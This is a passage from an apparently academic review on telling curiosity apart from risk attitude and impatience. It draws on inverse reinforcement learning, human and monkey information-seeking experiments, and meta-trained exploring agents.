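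Impatience can hide curiosity completely. Suppose the fee for the useful draw is due today and all payoffs arrive tomorrow. An agent that weights tomorrow's payoffs by 0.68 values the draw's usefulness at 17. If it also gets 8 from knowing today, it will pay up to 25. An observer who assumed the agent was perfectly patient would conclude that it was X.

Impatience can also look like curiosity. Most work in the field assumes *exponential discounting*, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Psychologists often find that people are better described by *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*) after a delay of *t*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership that has a reward of −1, exercise with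 a reward of −16 one step later, and health benefits with a reward of 30 one step after that. With *k* equal to 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the agent buys the membership. Once the agent is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it doesn't exercise.

Someone might order a medical test intending to act on the result, then never start the treatment. An observer who saw only that the result changed nothing could wrongly conclude that the person wanted the information for its own sake. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting doesn't contain enough information about their rewards to identify the right optimal policy. A signal the agent can't use avoids the observer's mistake because the agent has no later step to abandon.

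Most inverse reinforcement learning also assumes risk neutrality. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption by giving the agent a utility function over its total reward, separate from the reward itself. They treat the reward as known and try to recover the utility function. Even with the reward known, behaviour in a single environment does not determine a unique utility function. Two utility functions can both explain everything the agent did there but share no optimal policy once the probabilities or the rewards change.

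Their model also allows an agent's choices to depend on how much it has already earned. For example, someone with 1,000 euros might gamble on winning 150 or nothing, while someone with no money would take a sure 50. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab to plan their moves in a small game, 10 gave answers that depended on their earlier winnings. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests a problem for experiments that measure how much reward an agent will give up for signals over many rounds. If the agent's balance grows between rounds, a change in its attitude to risk could look like a change in its curiosity, so each offer should start from the same balance.

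The model also suggests a cleaner method. Risk attitude has no effect on choice when nothing is left to chance. If the experimenter gives an agent a sure 50 in place of the ticket and offers it a look at an unrelated coin, its payment is certain whether or not it looks. Risk attitude therefore can't explain anything the agent gives up to see the coin.

Scepticism is hardest to answer when the observer assumes almost nothing. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about an observer that tries to learn an agent's reward and its behavioural model together from the same behaviour, favouring the simplest combination. They found that this observer always faces degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the agent wrong. For instance, Y could buy an unusable draw because it wants to know the result, or because it wants money and falsely believes that looking brings money.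 Behaviour alone will not rule out every such pairing of motive and belief, so any test of curiosity has to assume something about what the agent believes, and should check that assumption separately.

### Choosing the environments

Under some assumptions, an observer can quickly learn how much an agent values each state by choosing the environments it faces. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst, halving the list of candidates each time. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the gamble is worth as much as the state. One environment can contain many such choices, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm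 of the number of states and of the precision required.

The same method of halving the range measures what an agent will pay for a signal. Suppose the experimenter knows that Y values an unusable draw at between 0 and 40. Y refuses it at 20 and 10, accepts it at 5 and 7.50, and refuses it at 8.75. These five offers narrow the value to between 7.50 and 8.75. Any number of offers of a useful draw at 10 or 40 would not have narrowed the range.

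Few experimenters have complete control over the environment, so Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which they could change only the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best single maze they tried, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5. They also studied experimenters who have a limited choice of environments and always pick the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy.

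Financial advisers face a similar problem when they ask clients about risk. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, assume that a client's attitude is one of a finite list of candidates, each made up of a cost for every outcome, a rule for weighting bad outcomes and, for long-run decisions, a discount factor. They prove that for any two candidates, there is a question that clients with those attitudes would answer differently. Random questions eventually identify the right candidate with certainty, and in simulations, questions designed to distinguish between the leading candidates identified it much faster.

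Their proof needs at least three different outcomes. If every option is a ticket that yields either 100 or 0, anyone who prefers 100 will choose the ticket with the best chance of it, whatever their attitude to risk. Choices between tickets therefore don't reveal risk attitude, but a choice between a ticket and a sure 40 does. The risk-neutral agent keeps a ticket with an even chance of 100, while the agent with square-root utility takes the 40.

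Each of these methods relies on a different assumption. Amin and Singh assume that the agent maximises its expected reward, and that reward depends only on the agent's current state, so "has seen the draw" would have to count as a state. Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing the agent's best policies in every possible environment determines its utility function, but only if the observer already knows the reward. An observer who suspects an agent of curiosity has to learn both the reward and the utility function, a problem they leave open. Cheng and colleagues let cost and risk attitude vary together, but their method requires the true combination to be on a list of candidates. A test for curiosity can follow their approach by listing the motives that theorists have proposed and finding offers where those motives lead to different choices.

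### A test with four signals

The ticket's useful, unusable and irrelevant signals separate most of the motives. The last signal is *pure noise*, a screen that shows a random digit generated at that moment and then erased. Unlike the unrelated coin, which has already landed, the screen gives the agent no fact to learn.

The table shows the most that each agent would pay. Each draw offers an even chance of 100, and in the useful draw the agent can swap that chance for 50. The agents that care about timing have linear utility and, in the Kreps-Porteus formula, a second function that either squares its input or takes its square root. The last agent gets 8 from any observation it could not predict.

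| What the agent values | Useful draw | Unusable draw | Unrelated coin | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, risk-neutral (agent X) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness, risk-averse | 21.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness and early resolution | 31.7 | Pays to see it | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness and late resolution | 21.9 | Pays to avoid it | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness and knowing (agent Y) | 33 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
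| Usefulness and surprise | 33 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The useful draw alone does not reliably show why an agent wants information. The risk-averse agent and the agent that prefers late resolution have exactly the same highest price for it, although the first is indifferent to an unusable draw and the second would pay to keep it hidden. The unusable draw shows whether an agent cares about information for reasons other than its usefulness. The coin then shows whether the agent wants to know things in general or only cares about when its own gamble resolves, and the noise shows whether it wants to know or likes surprise.

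Some results would still be ambiguous. An agent that wants to know only about matters that affect it would buy the unusable draw and ignore the coin, just like an agent that prefers early resolution. Changing the prize helps distinguish them, because a smaller prize makes early resolution worth less to a Kreps-Porteus agent, while an agent that wants to know has no reason to pay less.

Changing the odds separates a liking for knowledge from a liking for good news. Consider three agents that would each pay 8 for an unusable draw at even odds:

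| What the agent likes | Ticket wins 1 time in 10 | Ticket wins 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the result (a fixed 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Information (8 per bit) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Good news (16 for seeing a win) | 1.60 | 14.40 |

The noise column is the least reliable part of the test, because an agent may treat each digit as a fact worth knowing. If the agent buys a look at the coin but not the screen, surprise can't be its motive. If it buys both, the result is less informative, and the experimenter can try repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. An information-seeking agent loses interest in the tosses, while an entropy-seeking agent keeps watching.

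### The Horizon Task

Psychologists already do part of this job with the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. People play short games with two slot machines. Each machine gives between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around an average that the player doesn't know. The first four plays are compulsory. In some games the player must play one machine once and the other three times, and in others each machine twice. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

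The relevant comparison is between the player's first free choices in the two kinds of game. Up to that point, the player has seen the same information in both. In a game with six free choices, the player can use what the first one reveals, but a game with only one ends before the information can help.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled the data of 1,392 people who had played 169,376 of these games. The standard model of the task gives the probability of choosing machine A as

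$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-(\Delta R+\alpha\,\Delta I+B)/\eta\big]}$$

where Δ*R* is how much more machine A has paid on average so far and *B* is a bias towards one side of the screen. Δ*I* is 1 if the player knows less about A, −1 if the player knows less about B, and 0 if they have seen both equally often. The *information bonus* α is measured in points. If α is 5, the player treats the less familiar machine as though it had paid 5 points more. The *decision noise* η measures how weakly the choice depends on any of this. Both were higher when players had six choices than when they had one.

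The rise in α is good evidence that people look more when looking is useful. It doesn't show whether they also want information for its own sake, because choosing a machine means accepting its payout as well as learning from it. For someone who knows how widely payouts scatter but nothing about the averages, the next payout from a machine seen once has a standard deviation of about 11.3 points, compared with 9.2 for a machine seen three times. In the game with one choice, α therefore combines any wish to know with the player's attitude to a riskier bet. If both are the same in the longer game, subtracting the one-choice α from the longer game's α removes them and leaves the effect of usefulness. To separate the wish to know from the attitude to risk, an experiment would have to let players see a machine's payout without receiving it.

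Researchers call the rise in η *random exploration* because noisier choices lead people to try things they would otherwise miss. But noise in this model is whatever the model fails to explain, so a more complicated rule could look like noise. Luo and colleagues tested this by training seven kinds of neural network to predict the same choices. If the extra noise in long games were a hidden pattern, flexible networks should learn it and predict choices in long games as accurately as in short ones.

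The networks predicted choices better overall, but were still less accurate for long games than for short ones. Without the player's identity, they predicted 81.1 per cent of first free choices in short games and 73.1 per cent in long ones. With it, they predicted 81.9 and 75.9 per cent. The gap was already present in people's first game, at 82.8 against 75.3 per cent, so practice can't fully explain it. Within long games, choices generally became more predictable as fewer plays remained, which fits the idea that people explore less when they have less time to use what they find.

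The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its discussion. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap does not by itself prove that the choices are random, because the networks had no data on where people were looking, how alert they were or whether they were bored. Whether or not the choices are random, the amount of unexplained variation depends on how useful information is, so an experimenter testing for curiosity should estimate that variation separately for each signal.

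### Ruling out other reasons to pay

An agent could buy an unusable signal because it has misunderstood the offer. It may think that the fee improves its odds, or that it can still swap the ticket. The experimenter can ask it beforehand what the ticket will pay after each possible result, and repeat the test with reworded instructions. The experimenter can also check how the agent responds to useful signals. If it pays to see the draw and then keeps a losing ticket that it could have swapped for 50, its purchases of unusable signals are weak evidence of what it wants.

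A more careful agent might understand the offer but doubt it. If X thinks there is one chance in four that the swap will still be open, the draw is worth 6.25 to it, and it will pay 5 just as Y does. It may also hope to learn something about the draws that will help in later rounds. The experimenter can check for this by comparing what the agent pays in the last round, as in the Horizon Task's game with one choice, with what it pays for the same offer when many rounds remain. If the agent pays less as the end approaches, it probably expected to use the information. An agent also has less reason to doubt the offer after it has seen a hundred tickets pay out with no chance to swap.

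Habit is harder to rule out in a learned agent, because training may have rewarded looking so often that the agent looks whenever it can. Changing the appearance of the offer, or requiring an unfamiliar action to see the draw, will weaken a habit tied to familiar cues. A sharper check is to show the agent the result for free, leave the result on display, and then offer to sell the agent another look. An agent that wanted to know the result has no reason to pay for it now, so one that pays again is probably repeating what it did in training, or has failed to notice that it already has the answer.

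An agent that chooses partly at random will sometimes buy a draw whether or not it wants the result. Suppose X and Y both choose according to the Horizon Task's formula, with η equal to 5 and no bias. Offered an unusable draw for 5, X buys it 27 per cent of the time and Y 65 per cent, so a single purchase is only about 2.4 times as likely to come from Y. Over 20 offers, X averages about 5 purchases and Y about 13. A better measure is the price at which the agent buys half the time, which the experimenter can find by repeating the offer at several prices. That price is 0 for X and 8 for Y, however noisy their choices are. The experimenter should also offer the agent a blank card, because an agent that buys blank cards as often as unusable draws has shown no interest in the result.

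## What experiments with people and monkeys show

The lottery experiments by Bennett and colleagues measured how much money people give up for a signal they cannot use. The informative cards were free on a quarter of trials and otherwise cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from any winnings. Forty people took part in each of the two experiments. They chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, giving up an average of 2.87 per cent and 2.75 per cent of the money available.

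Participants in the first experiment played 112 lotteries, and their interest in the cards did not fade noticeably. If they had bought information only to learn how the lottery worked, they should have stopped buying it. But an hour in a laboratory may be too short for people to unlearn a lifetime of experience that looking is usually worthwhile.

Bennett and colleagues also addressed two less obvious explanations. People might prefer informative cards because they stop attending to the others and get bored. To keep people attentive, the researchers included a card with a white X in about one trial in ten, and anyone who failed to press a key within 1.5 seconds lost a dollar. People might also pay for information because they dislike variation in their payoffs, since a fee taken out of winnings shrinks the prize and so reduces that variation. But the preference for informative cards was strongest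 when the cards were free and the two gambles were identical.

The best-fitting model subtracts a penalty for time spent uncertain, and it fitted better than a model based on money alone for 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment. Bennett and colleagues point out that the penalty can be rewritten as a bonus for information without changing any prediction, so this result doesn't show that people dislike uncertainty. They suggest that brain recordings might distinguish disliking uncertainty from liking information, since the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits.

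Economists have found that people give up similarly modest amounts of other rewards for early information. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2016) let people in the laboratory spend time on YouTube instead of a tedious task, and used lotteries to make the amount of each uncertain. On average, people gave up about 4 per cent of their total consumption to learn the outcome sooner, mainly because a minority cared a great deal. The Epstein-Zin models implied that people would give up far more for early news about lifetime consumption, although a laboratory session is a poor guide to how people would choose over a lifetime.

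### Information and risk in the same choices

Testing whether a preference for information comes from an attitude to risk requires measuring both in the same subjects. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, did this with 565 people and four rhesus monkeys.

People chose between two offers on each of 150 trials. Each offer showed four stacks of coins worth a cent each, and the computer picked one stack at random as the payment. The average stack in an offer had 5, 6 or 7 coins. In a *safe* offer, all four stacks were the same height. In a *50/50* offer, two stacks had four coins more than the average and two had four fewer. In a *25/50/25* offer, one stack had four coins more than the average, one had four fewer and two had the average number.

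The colour of an offer showed whether the participant would find out which stack the computer had picked. Participants read in the instructions that finding out had no effect on payment. The colours swapped meanings about halfway through, so that a preference for a colour, such as orange, could not be mistaken for a preference for information.

The monkeys chose between sets of bars that represented amounts of juice. After an informative choice, a box marked the bar the monkey would get, and after an uninformative one, it marked a bar at random. Half a second before the juice arrived, the screen always showed the true amount, and the juice came from a spout already in the monkey's mouth. The monkey therefore had time to get ready to drink after either choice, so preparation is an unlikely reason for wanting the earlier cue.

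People chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time. On average they gave up 1.00 cent for it, or 17 per cent of the mean expected reward. One of the monkeys gave up 0.048 millilitres of juice, or 16 per cent.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of an offer contributed to its value. A simplified version of their model is

$$V=\beta_1 E+\beta_2 S+\beta_3 I+\beta_4\,(I\times S)$$

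where *E* is the expected payment, *S* is its standard deviation, and *I* is 1 for an informative offer and 0 otherwise. The higher an offer's value compared with the alternative, the more often the subject chooses it. The weight β₂ measures the attitude to risk when there is no cue. The weight β₄ measures how much more a cue is worth when the payment is more uncertain.

Most people were risk-averse, while three of the monkeys were risk-seeking and the fourth was neutral. Yet β₄ was positive on average in every monkey, and among people who avoided risk, people who sought it and people with no clear attitude to it. The neutral monkey tended to seek risk in some sessions and avoid it in others, and its β₄ was positive in both kinds of session.

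The evidence for individual people is much weaker. β₄ was positive in 60 per cent of them, but statistically significant in only 14 per cent (12 per cent positive and 2 per cent negative). Each person made only 150 choices, compared with about 15,000 for the neutral monkey, so many real effects would go undetected.

The contrast between species may also reflect differences in how they were tested. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that monkeys may gamble in laboratories because the stakes are tiny, the gambles come in quick succession, and the animals learn the odds from experience. People might gamble more under the same conditions, so comparisons among people, and between sessions with the same monkey, are better evidence that the attitudes are separate.

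### Which kind of uncertainty matters

The two risky offers allowed Bromberg-Martin and colleagues to ask what people and monkeys count as more uncertain. For the human task, the main candidates give these values:

| Measure of uncertainty | 50/50 offer | 25/50/25 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4 coins | 2.8 coins |
| Range | 8 coins | 8 coins |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

An agent that valued information in proportion to the number of bits would value the cue 50% more on the 25/50/25 offer than on the 50/50 offer. People and monkeys instead valued it more on the 50/50 offer. A model based on standard deviation also predicted their choices better than models based on range or entropy.

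This is evidence against the simplest account of curiosity as a wish to reduce entropy. The monkey task also varied the gap between good and bad payments, which does not affect entropy. The standard-deviation model, in which a larger gap makes a cue more valuable, again did best. The human data can't show whether the stakes matter because the gap between stacks was always the same.

### A risk account that fits the same data

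Bromberg-Martin and colleagues conclude that people and monkeys treat information as an incentive in its own right. Their results count against theories in which a single curvature produces attitudes to both risk and information, since these predict that risk-averse people will value information differently from risk-seeking people. But a Kreps-Porteus agent, which has two curvatures, could show the same pattern.

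In the regression, a gamble's spread has a weight of β₂ when there is no cue and the gamble resolves late, and β₂ + β₄ when a cue resolves it early. The coefficient β₄ therefore measures the difference between the subject's attitudes to early and late risk. A positive β₄ means the subject tolerates early risk more than late risk, as a Kreps-Porteus agent that prefers early resolution does.

Consider three Kreps-Porteus agents whose second function squares its input. The table shows what each would make of offers that average 6 coins:

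| Utility of *x* coins | 50/50 offer without cue | 50/50 offer with cue | Value of the cue | Value of the cue on a 25/50/25 offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (risk-averse without a cue) | 5.24 | 6.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| *x* (risk-neutral without a cue) | 6.00 | 7.21 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| *x*² (risk-seeking without a cue) | 7.21 | 8.41 | 1.20 | 0.86 |

All three would have a positive β₄ despite their different attitudes to late risk, and all three value the cue more on the 50/50 offer. This kind of risk account therefore predicts the preference for standard deviation over entropy. The experiment did not include a signal like the unrelated coin, which would have distinguished such agents from ones that want to know things in general.

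*Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?* provides some direct support for the tighter link in the Epstein-Zin formula. In its experiment, most people preferred early resolution and also had the combination of risk and time preferences from which the formula derives that preference. But someone who disliked risk and separately wanted to know the result would fit the formula too.

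The human task also did not separate wanting to know early from wanting to know at all. Participants who chose an uninformative offer never learned which stack had paid, because they received their winnings as a lump sum at the end. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which participants always saw the result, either immediately or about 12 seconds later. The analysis included 210 people. On average, they valued seeing the result sooner, though the effect was significant in only 21 per cent of individuals. Three monkeys likewise valued a cue more when it came longer before the reveal.

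### Paying to learn nothing

Neither account explains why people paid for cues about safe offers, in which all four stacks were the same height. They paid 0.72 cents for a cue about a safe offer, compared with 1.06 cents when the payment was uncertain. Neither a Kreps-Porteus agent nor an agent that valued information gain would pay anything for a cue about a safe offer, because the participant could already see what the payment would be.

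The safe offers serve as a control, as a blank card would, because their cue reveals nothing. If whatever made people pay for an empty cue also operated when the cue was informative, they paid only the remaining 0.34 cents to resolve the uncertainty. The headline figure of 1.00 cent would then be about three times the value of the information.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people wanted another visual cue or confirmation that the money would reach their accounts, whereas the monkeys could taste the juice. People who correctly reported what the colours meant also paid, so misreading the colours doesn't explain the payments. But if participants doubted that they would get the money, the cue gave them information, and part of the 0.72 cents was a payment for that information.

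Neurons in the monkeys' lateral habenula reflect the combined value of juice and information. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded 375 neurons in this brain structure, where neurons fire more when an outcome is worse than expected. Many of them fired less as an offer's total value rose, whether that value came from juice or from information. When the researchers applied a weak current there as the second offer appeared, the monkeys chose that offer less often, as if it had lost 0.164 millilitres of juice for one animal and 0.036 for the other. Any animal that trades juice for information must combine their values somehow, so this finding doesn't show why the monkeys valued the information.

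### Knowing, or hearing good news

Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023), in *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, varied the odds of good news in a task with 279 people. On each of 100 gambles, participants chose whether to see the result at once or keep it hidden, then waited 20 seconds for the points. The chance of a win ranged from 1 to 99 per cent, and the prize changed with it so that every gamble was worth 500 points on average. Half the gambles involved losses instead.

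People wanted to know the result more as a win became more likely, and generally less as a loss became more likely. An agent that valued information by the bit would be equally interested at probabilities of 1 and 99 per cent, since learning the result would yield 0.08 bits on average in both cases. A liking for good news explains the pattern better. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025), people who had to pay for the result also wanted it more when the outcome was positive and when it was likely, though likelihood had a weaker effect for losses.

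The results for wins also suggest that standard deviation is not a good general measure of what makes information attractive. People were keener to know the result of a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of 505 points than one with a 1 per cent chance of 50,000, although the first has a standard deviation of about 50 points and the second about 4,975. The offers in Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' human task were all symmetrical around their average, so a good result was never more likely than a bad one.

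The evidence about stakes also conflicts. Liew and Newell's *Invariance of Information Seeking Across Reward Magnitudes* (2021) found, in several experiments with numbers and pictures, that people's preference for information stayed largely constant as rewards grew. This is what we would expect if people simply want to know, but it doesn't fit the monkeys' choices or the Kreps-Porteus model. However, how often people choose information may be a poor guide to how much they value it. If information is free, someone who likes it slightly and someone who likes it a lot will both choose it every time.

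In other animals, the appeal of good news is an even stronger alternative to curiosity as an explanation for seeking information. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which animals choose between an option that signals whether food is coming and one that doesn't. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food. Rats also prefer it, but not when it yields much less food, and goldfish show no preference.

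Simple conditioning could produce this behaviour. A light that always comes before food becomes attractive, while the animal largely ignores a light that means no food. Only the informative option ever shows an attractive light. Consistent with this, pigeons don't seem to seek signals when only the bad outcome has a clear signal. Rats, however, still prefer the informative option when no conspicuous signal comes before food, which suggests that attractive signals aren't their only reason for choosing it. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) found that both uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement guided where two monkeys looked.

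A few experiments remove the gamble. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek with no rewards. Two buttons each made a puppet appear, and its location varied more with one button than with the other. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the button with moderate variation. An attitude to risky rewards can't explain this because there were no rewards. But the monkeys were creating uncertain events, not checking a fact, so they may have enjoyed mild surprise more than knowing.

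### No single trait

Liew and colleagues found that how often people chose to look was almost unrelated to their answers on five questionnaires, which covered personality, curiosity, intolerance of uncertainty, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and what they would want to know in everyday situations. People who looked often when they could win also looked often when they could lose, with a correlation of 0.73, so their choices were not just noise. If people had one general appetite for information, those who described themselves as curious should also have looked more. Liew and colleagues conclude that information preference is not a single trait.

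They also cite a reanalysis of several experiments, including those of Bennett and colleagues, in which people who were more willing to take free information tended to be less willing to pay for it. There is no settled explanation, but Liew and colleagues suggest that people may seek free information out of a wish to explore and costly information out of a need for safety. If so, an experimenter who measured each person's attitude to information with a single number could rank the same people differently depending on whether the information was free.

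### What carries over to artificial agents

An experimenter can use the choice task of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues with any agent that chooses between offers. The offers should vary independently in average payment, spread and whether a cue follows, and they should include safe offers and labels that swap meanings. *Three diverse motives for information sharing* (2024) shows how to add usefulness as a factor. Its participants decided whether to get information about stocks, and they could use that information to change their portfolios only on some trials. The news varied separately in how useful, uncertain and welcome it was, so a regression could estimate the weight each person gave to each factor.

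Embrey and colleagues have shown that people also seek unusable information when they have to learn the options' rewards from experience, as most artificial agents do. Their participants had to discover that one option averaged 40 points and the other 60. For one group, the worse option also revealed the result early. The odds of choosing the worse option were 1.76 times as high in this group as in a group that had the same rewards but no early information. Afterwards, all participants estimated how many points a win from each option gave. The same check would be useful for an artificial agent, which might choose the informative option only because it overestimates the reward.

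Artificial agents are easier to test in some respects. An experimenter can restore an agent to the same state for thousands of trials, and so doesn't have to rely on a group average when only 14 per cent of individuals show a clear effect. The experimenter may also be able to alter the agent's internal activity and see whether its choices shift, as Bromberg-Martin and colleagues did with electrical current.

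Delay is harder to translate to learned agents. Twenty seconds of waiting can be unpleasant for a person, but a program that runs only when it receives an input does nothing in that time. The experimenter has to measure delay in steps that the agent processes, and the effect will depend partly on how training discounted later rewards. Questionnaires are unlikely to help, even though a language model can fill them in, because people's answers hardly predicted whether they looked.

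The largest difference is how much the experimenter can know about the subject's past. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a theory that starlings choose useless signals in the laboratory because, in the wild, a bird that learns no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere. *Why do we seek information about the future?* (Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov, 2026) argues more generally that the values people and animals place on information suit several problems they face in nature. Experimenters can't test these ideas by rerunning a starling's evolution without useful signals, but a designer can train one agent where looking helps and another where it never does, then offer both the same useless signal.

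## What agents trained on reward alone learn about looking

Comparing two such agents first requires training one that looks for information. An exploration bonus would produce one, but the designer would then have built in the preference. *Meta-reinforcement learning* can produce one with task reward alone, by training an agent with memory on many tasks so that it learns how to learn within a new one.

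Suppose lever A always pays 0.6, while lever B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with even odds. With one pull, A is the better choice, since B averages 0.5. With 30 pulls, an agent that sticks to A collects 18, while an agent that tries B first and then keeps the better lever averages 23.7. Training on total reward therefore strengthens the habit of trying B first, provided that the agent can remember what B paid, even though the agent gets no separate reward for gaining information.

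### Exploring without a bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed that an agent trained on reward alone needs three conditions to learn to explore. The task must repeat, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit an early action for the reward it makes possible later. To test this, they trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to play simple games. The model received a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and estimated how much reward each action would bring.

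In the first game, each of three levers paid out with its own fixed probability. After each episode, a new set of levers replaced the old one with probability 1/*n*, so a task lasted *n* episodes on average. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an oracle that always pulls the best lever. *Thompson sampling*, a standard exploration method, draws a payout rate for each lever from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then pulls the lever with the highest draw.

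| Average episodes per task | Meta-trained agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

The agent's score in one-episode tasks was indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of 0.130. The score also depended on memory. When the agent could see only the last 32 tokens (the small units a language model reads) of its record, it scored −0.052, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

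The second game was a grid in which the agent had to find a goal without falling into holes, and earned more for getting there faster. The agent scored 0.670 when each grid lasted 30 episodes on average. Episodes were longer than in the first game, so the agent needed more memory, and cutting its record from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score to 0.120.

Rentschler and Roberts inferred exploration mainly from reward, so their scores don't establish their conclusion that exploration vanishes without repetition or memory. Exploring can't raise the reward in a one-episode task, so an agent that looked compulsively would have scored the same as one that had stopped looking. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero there. The short-memory agent's score is ambiguous too, because the agent could have explored constantly and forgotten everything it found.

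Their counts of visited squares are more direct, but they cover ten trials in one grid. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and the one below it. From the eighth episode on, that share was 73 per cent, and the agent was reaching the goal and rarely falling into holes. This looks more like a search that gradually spreads outwards than one that starts wide and then narrows. In some trials the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

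Each task also ends at random, so an agent in the 30-episode condition can always expect another 29 episodes, however many it has already played. Because the agent never knows that an episode is its last, we can't test whether it would stop looking then, as a purely instrumental agent should.

### When exploration is a by-product

The third condition mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. They removed all credit for later episodes, so that training rewarded only what the agent earned in the current one. The agent did about as well as before in the lever game. In the grid, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which was still well above random play.

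Their explanation is *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. Suppose lever A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, nobody has tried lever B, and every payout rate seemed equally likely at the start. The best estimates are 0.58 for A and 0.50 for B, so an agent that compares estimates pulls A. Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible rate for each lever at random and pulls the lever with the higher draw. It pulls B 42 per cent of the time, because B's range of plausible rates is wide enough that its draw often beats A's.

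A network trained to predict the next reward would normally learn the average and pull A. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's estimates instead vary erratically with the details of its record, so that each works like a random draw. As evidence accumulated, the estimates would settle down and the model would explore less. The grid requires estimating reward many steps ahead, which is harder, and this could explain why credit for later episodes helped there.

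As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent repeatedly on the same levers, starting each trial from a different random record. Its choices varied between trials at first and then became more alike. But an agent that always compared average estimates would also do this, since different early records would favour different levers until the evidence converged. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

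If this explanation is right, an agent can explore well without valuing information even as a means. As in the Horizon Task, pulling a lever gives the agent both a payout and information, so erratic estimates are enough to make it try one. Offering the information without the payout would test the explanation. If looking at lever B reduced the agent's reward by 0.05 and gave no payout, an agent trained without credit for later episodes should refuse to look, even when the information would raise its reward in the next episode by far more than 0.05.

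Rentschler and Roberts also took the unusual step of generating all the training data with random actions, so the agent didn't have to discover for itself that exploring was worthwhile. Agents that gather their own data can fail to learn this. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods for maximising total reward across episodes fail to train when exploring means giving up immediate reward, even with simple levers. This is probably because an agent that can't yet use what it finds only loses reward by exploring, so training discourages exploration before it can become useful. *First-Explore* avoids the problem by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and then combining them.

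### Changing an agent's attitude to risk

Standard meta-training also makes an agent risk-neutral, as Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. The training scores a policy by its average reward over many tasks, so policies with the same average do equally well however much their rewards vary. The agent is *ambiguity-neutral* too, meaning that it acts in unfamiliar situations as though it knew the odds.

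They changed both attitudes by changing what the agent experienced in training. Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble paid 1, a red one −1 and a white one nothing. One urn was uniform, with marbles all of one colour, and the other was mixed. To change the attitude to risk, the experimenters tilted the draws according to the agent's own estimates of value:

$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta \hat V(o)}}{Z}$$

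Here *T* is the true probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, *V̂* is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Outcomes that the agent rates highly become more common when β is positive and rarer when it is negative. For small β, the value the agent learns for an action is roughly its average payoff plus β times the variance.

When β is −1, a tilted draw from an urn with five green and five red marbles is green only 12 per cent of the time, whereas a fair draw is green half the time. The agent therefore learns that the urn is worth −0.76 per draw, although it is really worth 0. An urn of white marbles gives white whatever β is, so the agent learns to prefer it. An observer who tested the agent with fair draws would call it risk-averse, but a risk-neutral agent that expected bad luck would choose the same way, which is again the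 problem of separating motives from beliefs.

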